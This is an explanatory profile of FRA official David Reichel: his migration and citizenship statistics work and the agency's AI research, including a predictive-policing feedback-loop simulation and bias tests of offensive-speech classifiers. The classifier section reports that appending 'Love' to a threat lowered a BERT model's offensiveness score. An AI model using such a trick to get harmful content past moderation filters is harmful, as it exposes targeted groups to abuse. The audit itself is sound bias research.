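# David Reichel: career and work at the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights

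## Training, posts and the agency he works for

David Reichel is a sociologist who works with statistics. He heads the Data and Digital Sector of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), an advisory and research body in Vienna. The sector does most of FRA's work on artificial intelligence (AI). His earlier field was migration. He worked at the International Centre for Migration Policy Development (ICMPD), an intergovernmental organisation also in Vienna, from 2007 until he joined FRA in 2014.

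### From sociology to the Data and Digital Sector

Reichel has a master's degree (Mag.) and a doctorate (Dr. phil.) in sociology from the University of Vienna, according to *Reichel, David*, a profile from his ICMPD years on the website of GLOBALCIT, a citizenship research network. He was already working in ICMPD's research department when he finished the doctorate. His projects there dealt mainly with migration statistics, migration policy, irregular migration and discrimination against immigrants.

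He defended the thesis in 2010 at the university's Institute of Sociology, with Hildegard Weiss as supervisor. It was about why immigrants apply for Austrian citizenship and what difference it makes to them once they have it. A lightly revised version came out the following year as a 202-page book, *Staatsbürgerschaft und Integration* ("Citizenship and Integration"). In the preface, Reichel (2011) remarks that sociologists had done little research on modern citizenship and that economists had produced most of the recent work on naturalisation. He also thanks Albert Kraler, with whom he published from 2008 until at least 2022.

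Reichel's degrees on record are in sociology, and no public biography mentions one in statistics, computer science or law, but statistics is his working method. In a text from about 2022 on his personal website, he says he has used R, a programming language for statistical analysis, for about 15 years, which means he began at roughly the time he started at ICMPD. He says the site's blog came from learning R in his "(little) free time", and mentions a book in progress called *Measuring Rights and Wrongs*. This is his own account, but he posts his analyses on the same site, so readers who know R can judge his work with it.

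He has also taught for years alongside his main job. He was an external lecturer at the University of Vienna while still at ICMPD. A later conference biography, *David Reichel*, lists courses there on quantitative methodology, migration and human rights. In 2020 he gave a seminar in Vienna on measuring human rights in Europe. Several biographies also mention teaching at "other universities" without naming them.

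Judging by his publications, Reichel began at FRA as a researcher working broadly on rights and statistics. By 2022 he was a project manager in the Research and Data Unit, in charge of the agency's research projects on AI and online content moderation (how platforms decide which posts to remove). Later biographies, such as *David Reichel* on the website of EIPA, a training institute for public officials, give the same job title and duties but place him in the Data and Digital Sector. The agency seems to have reorganised its units rather than given him a new job. The sector belongs to the Justice, Digital and Migration Unit, which existed by 26 April 2024, the date of FRA's *Record of Processing Activity According to Article 31 Regulation 2018/1725* (2024), a data protection form for a project on facial recognition and similar techniques in policing.

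Reichel probably became head of the sector between June 2024 and May 2025, though no public biography gives the date. The speaker page *Ann-Charlotte Nygard*, for a data protection conference in June 2024, lists Nygård as head. Reichel's own page for the same conference series, *David Reichel*, lists him as head above a list of sessions that includes 14 and 15 May 2025, but the biography underneath is an old one and the organisers may have changed the title later. The programme for *From Principles to Practice*, a panel held on 23 May 2025 at CPDP, a Brussels conference on computers, privacy and data protection, is firmer evidence, with a full biography of him as head of sector. He still held the post on 19 March 2026, when he gave the talk *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für Grundrechte und Demokratie* (Reichel, 2026), on AI as a challenge for fundamental rights and democracy.

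### What FRA may and may not do

FRA opened on 1 March 2007. It replaced the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia, which had worked in Vienna since 1997, and had a much wider remit. Molnár (2026) traces the agency's creation in *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights*. The EU treaties did not provide for such an agency, so the member states created it unanimously under a clause that lets the EU legislate when one of its objectives requires action but the treaties give it no specific power to act. The Council of Europe, the separate and older organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, feared that a strong agency would compete with it. The Commission's original proposal changed considerably during more than two years of negotiation.

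FRA's standard for its work is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The Charter became legally binding in December 2009 and applies to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. Several of its rights are directly relevant to automated decisions. In his 2026 talk, Reichel singled out data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and access to an effective remedy and a fair trial. The term "protected characteristic" recurs throughout the work on algorithms and means a trait, such as sex, ethnic origin or religion, on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination.

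FRA collects data and does research, advises the EU institutions and national governments, and informs the public about rights. It cannot enforce anything or hear individual complaints, so someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm has to go to a court, an equality body or a data protection authority. It also cannot rule on whether an EU act is lawful, which is a matter for the EU's Court of Justice, or on whether a member state has broken EU law, which is dealt with under the Commission's infringement procedure. It does not usually address recommendations to a single country, though its comparative reports do describe failings country by country.

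FRA may give a formal opinion on a draft EU law only if an EU institution asks for one, which is a significant limit for an agency that wants to influence legislation. The 2022 reform of its founding regulation left this limit in place. According to Molnár, FRA has begun to get round it in part by writing "legal position papers" on measures that are under political discussion but that the Commission has not yet proposed. It had published two by the time of Molnár's article, both on migration. The reform did widen FRA's field by making explicit that it may work on police cooperation and on judicial cooperation in criminal matters. Before that, it had mostly waited for a request in those areas, which include some of the most contested uses of AI.

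So the agency has to persuade, and its success is hard to measure. In its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2026), which covers 2025, FRA counts 179 references to its work in documents of EU and international institutions, 66 of them from the European Parliament. Citations are a weak measure, since a parliamentary report can cite FRA and change nothing. Molnár, who is friendly to the agency and calls it a trusted "centre of excellence", concedes that its effect depends on whether politicians act on its findings. The article also reports a sharper criticism from the legal scholar De Schutter, that a purely advisory body may turn political conflicts over rights into technical questions. That worry applies with some force to AI, where much of the argument is already about measurement.

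Morijn and Toggenburg, whom Molnár summarises, set out proposals to strengthen FRA, from better funding within its present mandate to a full "EU Fundamental Rights Authority" that could handle complaints and bring cases based on the Charter. Toggenburg has also written with Reichel about how courts use the Charter. The Commission must complete an evaluation of the agency by the end of April 2027, which would be the natural time to consider these proposals.

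Human rights bodies have traditionally relied on desk-based legal analysis. Molnár considers FRA novel because it adds surveys and statistics, and one of his article's three examples is the agency's report on bias in algorithms, a project that Reichel coordinated. Reichel is a sociologist who codes in R, which is unusual in human rights law but close to the norm at FRA.

### Where the sector sits and what it covers

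FRA has a director, Sirpa Rautio, and five units. Reichel's sector is one of three in the Justice, Digital and Migration Unit; the other two are Justice and Security, and Migration and Asylum. Joanna Goodey, a criminologist, heads the unit, so Reichel is two steps below the director. A Management Board of independent experts, most of them appointed by the member states, sets the agency's priorities.

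The sector is small. FRA assigns nine of its 115 staff to the "Data and Digital" activity for 2025. Three of the nine are seconded national experts, who are on loan from public authorities, universities or similar employers. The activity cost about €2.2 million out of a total of €26.2 million. Only €560,000 of that was direct spending, and the rest was the sector's share of overheads. Budgets of this size have to cover large surveys and fieldwork in many countries, which is one reason the agency's AI studies rely on a limited number of cases and interviews.

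The work centres on AI, data protection and online content moderation, according to Reichel's biography for the June 2025 meeting of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. In 2025 the staff also worked on data protection in law enforcement, children's safety online and, with the Council of Europe, a handbook on cybercrime law. For the research on illegal content and child safety, they gathered material on all 27 EU member states and did fieldwork in 11.

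Reichel's sector does most of the agency's AI research but not all of it, because its boundaries are loose. When Nygård was head, the sector also covered the EU's large databases for borders and security, but FRA's report on 2025 puts the agency's guidance on the new entry/exit system for travellers under Migration and Asylum. A 2025 study of 31 digital tools in the justice systems of seven countries appears under Justice and Security.

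Much of the sector's recent work concerns the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to Reichel's *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2024), slides for a talk in Luxembourg that week. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI, meaning AI for use in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, education, asylum and policing. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a bank uses it to hire, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

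FRA has no power to enforce the AI Act, but it is a permanent member of the Act's Advisory Forum. Member states coordinate through the AI Board, and in 2025 FRA was an observer in the Board's subgroups on high-risk AI and on prohibited practices. It also worked with the Commission's AI Office on a template for the rights assessment that certain deployers must carry out.

This work seems to need skills the unit did not start with. In the summer of 2026 the agency advertised for another expert on loan. The notice, *Seconded National Expert*, described the unit's existing staff as having backgrounds in law, social sciences and statistics. Applicants needed a degree in computer science, AI or a related field, or one in law or social science with a large component of these.

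### Who speaks in a FRA report

FRA publishes its reports in its own name. The list of the sector's main outputs in the report on 2025 gives a title but no author, and when the agency released its study of high-risk AI on 4 December 2025, the press release described it only as a new report from the agency (FRA, 2025). According to Reichel's biographies from 2025, he "coordinated and co-authored" several reports, including *Getting the future right* (2020), *Bias in algorithms* (2022) and the one on online content moderation. The older EIPA biography uses the vaguer phrase "was responsible for".

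There is no reason to doubt these descriptions, but they do not specify which pages Reichel wrote. He had co-authors, and many other people contribute to a FRA report. Contractors in each member state often supply the national material, which staff analyse before drafting and redrafting the report. A Scientific Committee of 11 outside experts advises on the method and gives an opinion on the agency's publications. It is therefore fair to cite a finding from *Bias in algorithms* as FRA's, from a project that Reichel led. Writing "Reichel found" would give him too much credit for others' work and make him personally answerable for policy recommendations that the agency adopted as an institution.

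His talks are harder to attribute to him alone. He chooses the words, but he speaks as an official, and the 2026 job advertisement asks the new expert to present research "in line with the Agency's position". A head of sector probably does not have much more latitude. He also shares some material with colleagues. Kolman (2025), *Protection of fundamental rights in the EU legal framework for artificial intelligence*, a talk by a colleague from the same sector, opened with a quotation that calls FRA "the globally biggest human rights data collector with a socio-legal research approach", and Reichel's slides of March 2026 open with the same quotation. His talks are good evidence of what he is prepared to defend in public, but poor evidence of whether he privately disagrees with the agency on some point, because he would be unlikely to mention it when speaking for FRA.

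Reichel states on his website that the views expressed are solely his and do not reflect those of his employer. He also publishes academic articles under his own name, usually with co-authors, and continued to do so after he moved into AI. The Migration Research Hub, a database of migration scholars and their publications, lists a 2025 article in *International Migration Review* that he wrote with Maarten Vink and Luuk van der Baaren.

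## Measuring migration, citizenship and human rights

Most of Reichel's academic work is about things that governments count badly. At ICMPD he studied migrants and citizenship, and after moving to FRA he also studied violence, treaties and court judgments. Two problems recur in these studies: some people are missing from the data, and a figure may not measure what its readers think it does.

### People missing from official data

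Much of Reichel's early work involved finding out what data existed. The PROMINSTAT project reviewed European countries' statistics on migration, integration and discrimination. Reichel wrote its report on Slovenia, and he and Albert Kraler wrote its report on Malta and its 2010 final report. CLANDESTINO, a project on undocumented migration, collected national estimates and graded their quality. Kraler, Reichel and Christina Hollomey wrote its report on Austria.

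Kraler and Reichel returned to undocumented migrants in *Measuring Irregular Migration and Population Flows* (2011). They objected that reports use figures that are often old and of unclear origin to suggest that irregular migration is rising. These reports also tend to assume that people become irregular only by entering illegally or, to some extent, by overstaying. But someone already living in a country can become irregular, for example when an authority refuses to renew a residence permit, and can stop being irregular by getting a new one. An estimate therefore has to include people who stop being irregular residents as well as those who become irregular. If 10,000 people enter a country irregularly in a year, nobody else becomes irregular, and 12,000 irregular residents leave or obtain papers, the irregular population shrinks by 2,000, though a count of arrivals alone would suggest growth.

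The article uses Eastern Europe as a case study and states how poor the data are, so it is probably more useful as a guide to reading such figures than as a source of them. Researchers cite a 2022 text by the same two writers for the similar complaint that authorities publish numbers of border apprehensions and deportations with little information on how reliable the numbers are.

Even immigrants with legal status can be hard to find. Researchers normally draw a random sample from a sampling frame, which is a list of everyone in the target group. Some countries have no population register to use for this. Where registers exist, they often lack country of birth or nationality, or go out of date because migrants move more than other people. Reichel and Morales, in *Surveying immigrants without sampling frames* (2017), examined one survey's approach to this problem.

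Interviewers for the Immigrant Citizens Survey questioned 7,473 people in 15 cities in seven EU countries. The survey targeted people aged 15 or over who had immigrated as non-EU citizens, had lived in the country for more than a year, and held a legal status or were renewing one. Reichel had co-written ICMPD's evaluation of the survey in 2012, and the article draws on that evaluation. The King Baudouin Foundation, one of the two organisations that managed the survey, paid for the evaluation.

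Only Spain and Germany had usable lists. Spain's local register even includes unauthorised immigrants. The registers in Berlin and Stuttgart did not reliably record country of birth, so the team selected people by nationality instead. That should have excluded most naturalised immigrants, but the sample still included a considerable number because the registers did not show their change of citizenship.

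In the other five countries, the team had to work without a list. In Belgium, they used the number of non-EU citizens in each neighbourhood and left out neighbourhoods where this group made up less than 10% of residents, because finding respondents there would have cost too much. Where the share was above 18%, interviewers followed a set route from a random starting point and called at households at fixed intervals. Where it was between 10% and 18%, they also asked each household whether anyone in the target group lived next door, a method called focused enumeration. Almost half of the 8,378 addresses were invalid, mostly because nobody eligible lived there. Interviewers reached someone at 2,760 addresses and obtained 1,028 interviews, or 37%.

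French interviewers telephoned random numbers, three-quarters of them landlines, in neighbourhoods grouped by their share of immigrants. They got 1,004 interviews from 6,350 contacts, about 16%. The response rate within the target group was probably higher, because the contacts seem to include people outside it.

Italy, Hungary and Portugal used location sampling, which works as follows:

1. Researchers list places where immigrants gather, such as markets, restaurants, ethnic shops and advice centres.
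2. They choose places from the list at random, and interviewers choose people at random in each place.
3. Interviewers ask each person which other places on the list he or she usually visits.
4. Analysts give less weight to people who visit many of the places, because they had more chances of selection.

The weights cannot correct for people who visit none of the places, so the method depends on a good list. It also depends on people agreeing to be interviewed. Portugal was the only one of the three to supply refusal rates. Overall, 53% of eligible people there refused, and 88% refused in the public places of Setúbal. In Budapest, the team added a population register to the list as one more "place". The register covered only naturalised immigrants, long-term residents and refugees, but it supplied 54% of the interviews.

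Reichel and Morales then compared the samples from these five countries with the 2011 census, which was not yet available when the survey teams planned their work.

| Characteristic | Samples compared with the census |
|---|---|
| Age | Slightly too few older people almost everywhere; too many aged 25–34 in Liège, Lisbon and Setúbal, and aged 35–44 in Paris |
| Sex | Too few women in Brussels, Liège and Lisbon; too many in Paris; fairly close elsewhere |
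| Year of arrival | Too few of the newest arrivals in most cities; otherwise good where teams used location sampling |
| Citizenship of the country of residence | Too few citizens in the Portuguese cities, Paris, Liège and Antwerp; too many in Brussels and, to a lesser extent, Budapest |
| Higher education | Close in Budapest and Liège; too many graduates in Milan, Naples, Antwerp and Brussels; too few in Greater Lisbon |

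No method was clearly better than the others. In Belgium, for example, the same method produced errors in opposite directions in the citizenship figures. The census is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes people born abroad with the country's nationality, such as the children of Portuguese emigrants in the former colonies, whom the survey excluded. Reichel and Morales could not tell how much of the mismatch between the survey and the census came from these differences in definition, from the sampling or from refusals.

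They still conclude that location sampling can be more accurate than traditional methods, and they recommend combining it with any available register, even an imperfect one. The recommendation has better support than the claim about accuracy, since more than half of the Budapest sample, the most successful of the location samples, came from a register.

### Citizenship and the naturalisation rate

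In *Do Legal Regulations Hinder Naturalisation?* (2011), Reichel examined whether fewer immigrants become citizens where the law makes it harder. He compared the naturalisation rates of 25 EU countries, Norway and Switzerland with their scores on the Migrant Integration Policy Index (MIPEX). The index rates countries on criteria such as who may apply, how secure the new status is and whether people may keep their old citizenship.

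There is no official definition of this rate. Reichel (2012), in *Regulating Political Incorporation of Immigrants*, gives the usual one:

naturalisation rate = 100 × (people who acquire citizenship during the year) ÷ (foreign citizens living in the country at the start of the year)

Between 1998 and 2010, the naturalisation rate across European countries averaged 3.9%. Luxembourg and Greece had the lowest average, 0.7%, and Sweden had one of the highest, 7.4%. Bulgaria and Romania had rates of up to 30% in 2008 and 2009, but Reichel doubted these figures. He suspected that they included people naturalised abroad, who were not counted among the foreign residents in the denominator, and that both countries undercounted their foreign residents.

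The naturalisation rate can also change without any change in the law. A country that has 100,000 foreign citizens and naturalises 5,000 a year has a rate of 5%. If 50,000 newcomers arrive, the rate drops to 3.3%, even though becoming a citizen is no harder than before. The newcomers cannot apply yet, because EU countries required between three and 12 years of residence.

Another measure is the share of all immigrants who have ever naturalised, which gives very different results for some countries. Lithuania had one of the lowest annual rates, between 1.2% and 1.3%, but the highest share of naturalised immigrants, almost 90% in a 2008 labour force survey. This is probably because it gave citizenship to most of its residents around the time of independence. EU governments had chosen the share as an official indicator of integration, but Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, lacked the data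 and calculated the annual rate instead. Reichel argued that the annual rate was the better choice because it reflects current policy, while the share reflects decades of past policy. He is right if the aim is to judge today's law, but the share is more informative about how many immigrants can vote, and he accepts that the choice depends on the question.

The 2011 comparison showed that countries with stricter laws had lower naturalisation rates, and that limits on dual citizenship mattered most. Reichel warned that with so few countries, a single unusual one could strongly affect the result. Later work has mostly supported him. *Explaining access to citizenship in Europe*, an analysis of individual immigrants, confirmed that favourable policies help them become citizens, especially after five to 20 years of residence. However, other factors, such as coming from a poor or unstable country,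 explained most of the variation. Jeremias Stadlmair's *Which policies matter?* (2017) covered nine EU countries from 1995 to 2014 and again found that dual citizenship policy was among the main influences, along with economic requirements and citizenship by birth in the country.

In his thesis and the 2011 book based on it, Reichel studied why individuals apply for citizenship, which country comparisons cannot reveal. He summarises the results in a post on his blog, *Citizenship acquisition of Brits in the EU*. People naturalise mainly for practical reasons, such as easier travel, less bureaucracy and better job prospects. Some do it for emotional reasons, because they feel they belong or want recognition as full members of society. EU citizens who naturalise in another EU country mostly do so for emotional reasons, since they already have most of the rights that come with citizenship.

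In the post, Reichel applies this to Britons after the Brexit vote, who were about to lose those rights. Eurostat's figures show that the number acquiring citizenship in other EU countries rose sharply in 2016 and 2017 and reached about 30,000 in 2019. Reichel reports that he had expected a steep rise for 2018 and was wrong. He takes the episode as a reminder that practical reasons matter more than emotional ones. It fits his thesis well, but the data don't record people's motives, and a sudden threat to residence rights is an unusual case to generalise from.

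The raw numbers also include people who would have naturalised anyway. In *The Brexit naturalisation effect, ten years on*, the citizenship researcher Maarten Vink later compared Britons with a group whose naturalisations had followed a similar trend before 2016. Vink estimated that Brexit led to about 11,000 extra naturalisations a year.

Reichel has worked with Vink on dual citizenship for years. With three others, they wrote *The international diffusion of expatriate dual citizenship* (2019), about countries that let citizens who naturalise abroad keep their original citizenship. The share of states that tolerate this rose from one-third to three-quarters in about half a century. To explain the timing, they used Cox models, which estimate how various factors change the chance that a state will start tolerating it at a given moment if it hasn't already. They attribute the rise to restrictions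 becoming harder to justify, states influencing each other, and governments wanting to keep ties with their emigrants.

A migrant can hold two citizenships only if the origin country does not withdraw its citizenship and the destination country does not require the migrant to give it up. The three-quarters figure covers only one of these conditions. Vink, van der Baaren and Reichel (2025), in *A global panel dataset of dyadic dual citizenship acceptance*, therefore recorded the rules for pairs of countries. The 201 states form 40,200 pairs, counting each direction separately, and the dataset has 1.8 million entries, one per pair per year, going back to 1960. In nearly 13,000 entries, special rules applied to that particular pair. They found that migrants are more likely to take the new citizenship where they can keep a legal link with the old country, which agrees with Reichel's 2011 result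 but is based on far more data. They also published the code so that others can check and update the dataset.

### Violence, treaties and judgments

Reichel's 2017 article on intimate partner violence in Europe examined the role of socio-economic status, inequality and the partner's behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether violence is more common when one partner has more education or income than the other, and later authors list Reichel among those who did not find that it is. These later authors suggest that the results conflict partly because some studies measure education and others income, and some look at physical violence and others at emotional abuse.

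The record of treaty ratifications is complete, but it doesn't show whether states keep the commitments they make. In *Regional diffusion, EU conditionality and Council of Europe treaty ratification 1949–2016*, Reichel, Vink and Grimheden (2019) again used a Cox model, this time to analyse when each of the Council of Europe's 47 member states ratified all 221 treaties it had opened since 1949. States were much more likely to ratify when they were about to join the EU, and when a neighbour ratified at the same time. Neighbours had a stronger influence among less democratic states, which they interpret as a sign of imitation, but neighbours could also be reacting to the same outside pressure.

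Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights reflect actual conduct more closely. Most of its cases are repetitive, meaning they raise a problem on which the Court has already ruled against the same country. In *A Decade of Violations of the European Convention on Human Rights*, Reichel and Grimheden (2018) studied violations from 2007 to 2017 and mapped which earlier "leading" cases the repetitive ones referred to. This mapping helps in interpreting the totals, because a hundred judgments against a country may all stem from one defect, such as slow courts, or from several connected defects that are harder to fix. Romania, Russia, Bulgaria and Ukraine had a wider variety of leading cases than other countries, and those cases were strongly connected.

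Reichel describes the work behind such counts in another blog post, *A data scientist's tale*. He downloaded the Chamber and Grand Chamber judgments of 2007 to 2020 from the Court's database, a total of 12,282 rows. The database had no column for the country, the article of the Convention or whether the Court had found a violation, so he had to extract these from case titles and a text field. He deleted 200 cases where the text field was empty. Another 385 had more than one decision, often because they had gone on to the Grand Chamber, and he kept only the latest decision for each, which left 11,685 cases.

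Punctuation caused the most difficulty, because semicolons separated the Court's findings but also appeared inside brackets within a finding. Reichel first corrected these one by one, then realised that he could delete everything in brackets. This was quick, but it often removed important information. Under Article 3, which prohibits torture, the brackets show whether a state had mistreated someone or had failed to investigate the mistreatment properly, a distinction that is lost in the cleaned data.

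At least one violation was found in 86% of the cases and none in the other 14%. He also coded judgments that decided some other question as having no violation, so the 14% is not the share of cases that states won. Most applications never reach a judgment, so the 86% is not an applicant's chance of success. Russia had the most violations, 3,822, or 24% of the total. Bulgaria had 760, but with about seven million people, it had roughly four times as many per head as Russia.

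Reichel also built a simple model that used the year, country and article to predict whether the Court would find a violation. It was right 83% of the time, a result he reports with a good deal of irony. Most findings in the data are violations, so guessing "violation" every time would also do well.

Reichel says the dataset needs more checking before anyone relies on it fully, so for a chapter with Gabriel Toggenburg comparing Austria with other countries, he instead spent a few hours copying figures from the Court's PDFs into a spreadsheet. His study with Grimheden had used a third source, the database on how states carry out judgments. The three sources do not give exactly the same number of violations, but the differences between countries are much the same in all of them.

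## How the agency's AI studies were done and what they found

FRA's research on AI began with short papers about data. *#BigData: Discrimination in data-supported decision making* (2018) pointed out that algorithms give questionable results when their data are outdated, incomplete or badly chosen. *Data quality and artificial intelligence* (2019) asked developers to be open about which data they use. FRA acknowledged in *Test algorithms for bias to avoid discrimination*, the press release for its 2022 report, that it had no hands-on evidence of how bias develops until that year.

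According to his biographies, Reichel coordinated the larger reports, which were based on new research. For these, FRA commissioned interviews with people who use AI, then experiments with algorithms, and then a study of social media posts.

### Interviews with people who use AI

FRA's *Getting the future right* (2020) examines how organisations were using AI and whether they considered people's rights. The consultancy Ecorys interviewed 91 officials and company employees in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain, using questions FRA wrote. It also interviewed ten experts from supervisory bodies, non-governmental organisations and law. The report concentrates on social benefits, predictive policing, healthcare and targeted advertising.

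The checks organisations made before using a system were mostly technical. Many had done the data protection assessment that EU law requires, but interviewees rarely mentioned a detailed test for discrimination. Most knew that AI could discriminate in principle, yet few thought their own system might. A common mistake was to believe that a system cannot discriminate if it has no information on sex, age or ethnic origin, when other data can act as proxies for these. Some company employees said that checking for rights problems was their clients' responsibility. Officials stressed that humans reviewed the system's output, but rarely explained what the reviewers did.

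The interviews were anonymous, and FRA usually withheld the country too. This helped people speak freely, but outsiders cannot check what they said. The sample is also too small to show how common these habits were in the EU. Some interviewees may have tested for discrimination without mentioning it, though the interviewers asked what assessments they had made. In the same report, FRA said it was considering simulations or online experiments, which would not depend on what users chose to tell it.

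### What counts as bias, and who did the technical work

In *Bias in algorithms* (2022), FRA uses "bias" to mean a difference in how an algorithm treats people that is linked to a protected characteristic, and examines it as a possible source of discrimination. Statisticians use the word more broadly, for any systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. Bias in FRA's sense is not always unlawful. A music service might play the same songs in a different order for men and women, but this probably would not put anyone at a disadvantage. By contrast, the Dutch tax authorities used algorithms that wrongly labelled about 26,000 parents as having committed benefit fraud, a disproportionate number of whom had an immigrant background.

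FRA designed the research, and a consortium of data scientists and lawyers led by Rania Wazir carried it out. FRA then did further analysis and wrote the report. The consortium also included the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna, according to *Bias in Algorithms*, an article by leiwand.ai, some of whose members took part in the research.

### A simulated city

The first experiment was about feedback loops, in which a system's predictions shape the data later used to update it. In predictive policing, software forecasts where crime will occur, the police patrol there, and the crimes they find become the data for the next forecast. The loop is called "runaway" if the system ends up recommending the same place regardless of how much crime there is.

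This is hard to study in a real city because nobody knows how much crime goes unrecorded. In a simulation, the researchers can set the true amount themselves. FRA's version worked as follows:

1. Crimes take place, about 200 a month, with a fixed share in each district. This is the true crime distribution.
2. Victims and witnesses report some of them. The standard reporting rate was 20%, based on German and Spanish surveys of crime victims.
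3. Patrols observe others. How many depends on the number of patrols in the district and on how observable the crime is. Car theft, for example, is easier to detect than tax fraud.
4. The reports and the patrols' observations together make up the police record.
5. An algorithm uses the record to predict where crime will occur, and the police allocate patrols accordingly.
6. After about a week, the new records go into the algorithm's data, the researchers retrain it, and the cycle starts again.

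Only the allocation of patrols changes during a run, so the researchers could see how far it had moved from the true crime distribution.

A hypothetical example, not from FRA's study, shows why the allocation rule in step 5 matters. Districts A and B each have 100 crimes a month, but the police record lists 60 in A and 40 in B. Each of ten patrols finds five crimes a month wherever it goes, and nobody reports crimes to the police.

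- **Patrols in proportion to the record:** Six patrols go to A and find 30 crimes, and four go to B and find 20. The record is now 90 to 60, which is still 60% to 40%. The error never grows, but it never disappears either.
- **All patrols to the top district:** The ten patrols find 50 crimes in A and none in B. A's share of the record rises to 73% after one month, 80% after two and 84% after three. The police seem to have more and more evidence that A is the problem.

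FRA's simulation with two districts gave similar results. Both districts had the same amount of crime, but one started with 20% of the patrols and the other with 80%. When patrols were assigned in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20/80. With naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method, the second district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

Naive Bayes produced a runaway loop even when the patrols started out evenly divided. In five of the ten runs, all the patrols ended up in the first district, and in the other five, they all ended up in the second. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. The districts had no real differences, so the algorithm must have been amplifying chance variations in the record.

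Proportional patrols led to a runaway loop even without machine learning when the districts had different amounts of crime and people reported few or no crimes. This contradicts FRA's statement at one point that a loop can occur only with machine learning. The report's technical annex gives a better explanation. The loop comes from the design of the system, because patrols generate the data that then direct the patrols, and machine learning makes it form faster.

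Crime reports can slow the loop because they do not depend on where the patrols are. Suppose that in the illustration residents also report 20 crimes a month in each district. With proportional patrols, the new entries are 50 for A and 40 for B, and A's share of the record falls from 60% to 58%. Reports slow the loop only if people in both districts are about equally likely to report crime. In FRA's simulation, when one district's reporting rate was more than double the other's and their true crime rates were similar, most patrols went to the district with less crime. When nobody reported anything, all the patrols could end up in a district where crime was less common but easier to see.

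Police attention is unequal in practice too. In FRA's 2019 survey, 22% of people in the EU who considered themselves part of an ethnic minority said the police had stopped them in the past year, compared with 13% of other people. More stops in a district are likely to lead to more recorded crime there.

The second simulation was closer to real software. It used a published model that treats crimes like earthquakes, with each one making others nearby more likely for a while. The simulated city had 25 areas with the same true crime rate, but five had higher rates in the historical record. The five areas with the highest predictions each received five times as many police as each of the others. After one simulated year, predictions had risen for the five areas with higher recorded rates and fallen for the rest.

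The researchers then gave the model a historical record that matched the true crime rates exactly. It still overestimated crime in the top areas, and the same happened with 138 areas based on car thefts in Berlin. This is probably the experiment's most useful result, because it means that a police force could fully correct its old data and still get distorted predictions.

FRA considered three main ways to weaken the loop:

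- **Higher reporting rates** supply more data that the patrols have not influenced.
- **Regularisation** adds a mathematical limit that prevents extreme predictions. If the limit is too strict, the predictions are no longer useful.
- **Downsampling** reduces the weight of crimes found in heavily patrolled areas. In the illustration, proportional patrols find 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. If the police keep 40% of A's and 60% of B's, they add 12 from each, which reflects the equal crime rates.

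Regularisation had "some success", and FRA considers a combination of techniques the most promising approach. But FRA gives no figures for how much any technique helped, so the evidence for the problem is much stronger than the evidence for the remedies.

The simulation also greatly simplifies policing. It was fully automatic, whereas real police officers can question a forecast or ignore it. FRA did not test any system in use, partly because most are proprietary and their workings are secret. The results therefore show how a runaway loop can form, but not how often one does. The same mechanism can operate outside policing. For example, a bank that lends only to applicants whom its model classifies as safe never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

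### Testing speech detection with invented sentences

The second experiment was about software that detects offensive posts. Platforms rely on it heavily. Of the hate speech that Facebook detected in early 2022, it found 96% itself and learned of the rest from users. Four years earlier, it had found only 38% itself. Outsiders cannot test most commercial systems, so the consortium built its own, with three models each in English, German and Italian:

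- **Model 1** looks at which words occur in a post and ignores their order.
- **Model 2** uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. A neural network then classifies the post.
- **Model 3** adapts BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, which takes the surrounding words into account.

The researchers trained the models on real posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. There were more than 90,000 in English, about 42,000 in German and about 108,000 in Italian.

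To test for bias, the researchers wrote sentence templates such as "I am […]" and "I hate all […]" and filled the gaps with terms for different groups. This gave over 7,300 sentences in English and about twice as many in each of German and Italian, where most terms have masculine and feminine forms. About half of the sentences were offensive. Only the group term changes within a template, so any difference in the scores must come from that term.

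The table shows the average probability, across the three models, that "I am […]" is offensive. The range in brackets gives the lowest and highest of the three models' probabilities.

| Term | English | German, masculine / feminine | Italian, masculine / feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 5% (2–9%) | 21% / 18% | 34% / 43% |
| Buddhist | 11% (2–23%) | 18% / 18% | 30% / 30% |
| Jewish | 33% (5–86%) | 18% / 19% | 67% / 47% |
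| Muslim | 72% (28–94%) | 23% / 21% | 78% / 90% |

The English score for "I am Christian" may be low partly because Christian is also a first name, but this cannot explain why "I am Muslim" scored so much higher than "I am Buddhist".

The researchers counted a sentence as flagged if a model gave it a probability above 50% of being offensive. In English, the average false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences wrongly flagged as offensive) was 60% for terms linked to Muslims, 51% for "gay" and 38% for "Jew". In Italian, it was between 66% and 85% for several groups, including Africans and Roma. For most other groups in English, the models failed to flag about half of the offensive sentences.

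The main cause is that these words appear so often in hateful posts that the models treat the words themselves as a sign of hatred. The English BERT model rated "I am a lesbian" 95% likely to be offensive, and the word "lesbian" accounted for almost all of that score. The same model rated "Kill all Europeans" 73% likely to be offensive, but only 45% after the researchers added the word "Love" at the end. A system like this can block posts in which people describe themselves, and can let through threats if the writer adds a word like "Love".

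More advanced models were not consistently fairer. "I am Jewish" scored 9% with the simple English model, 5% with word embeddings and 86% with BERT. All three were trained on the same posts, so BERT's higher score must come from an association learned in its earlier training. For "I am Christian" in the Italian feminine form, the three scores ranged from 0% to 93%. An average can therefore hide how much worse one model performs than another.

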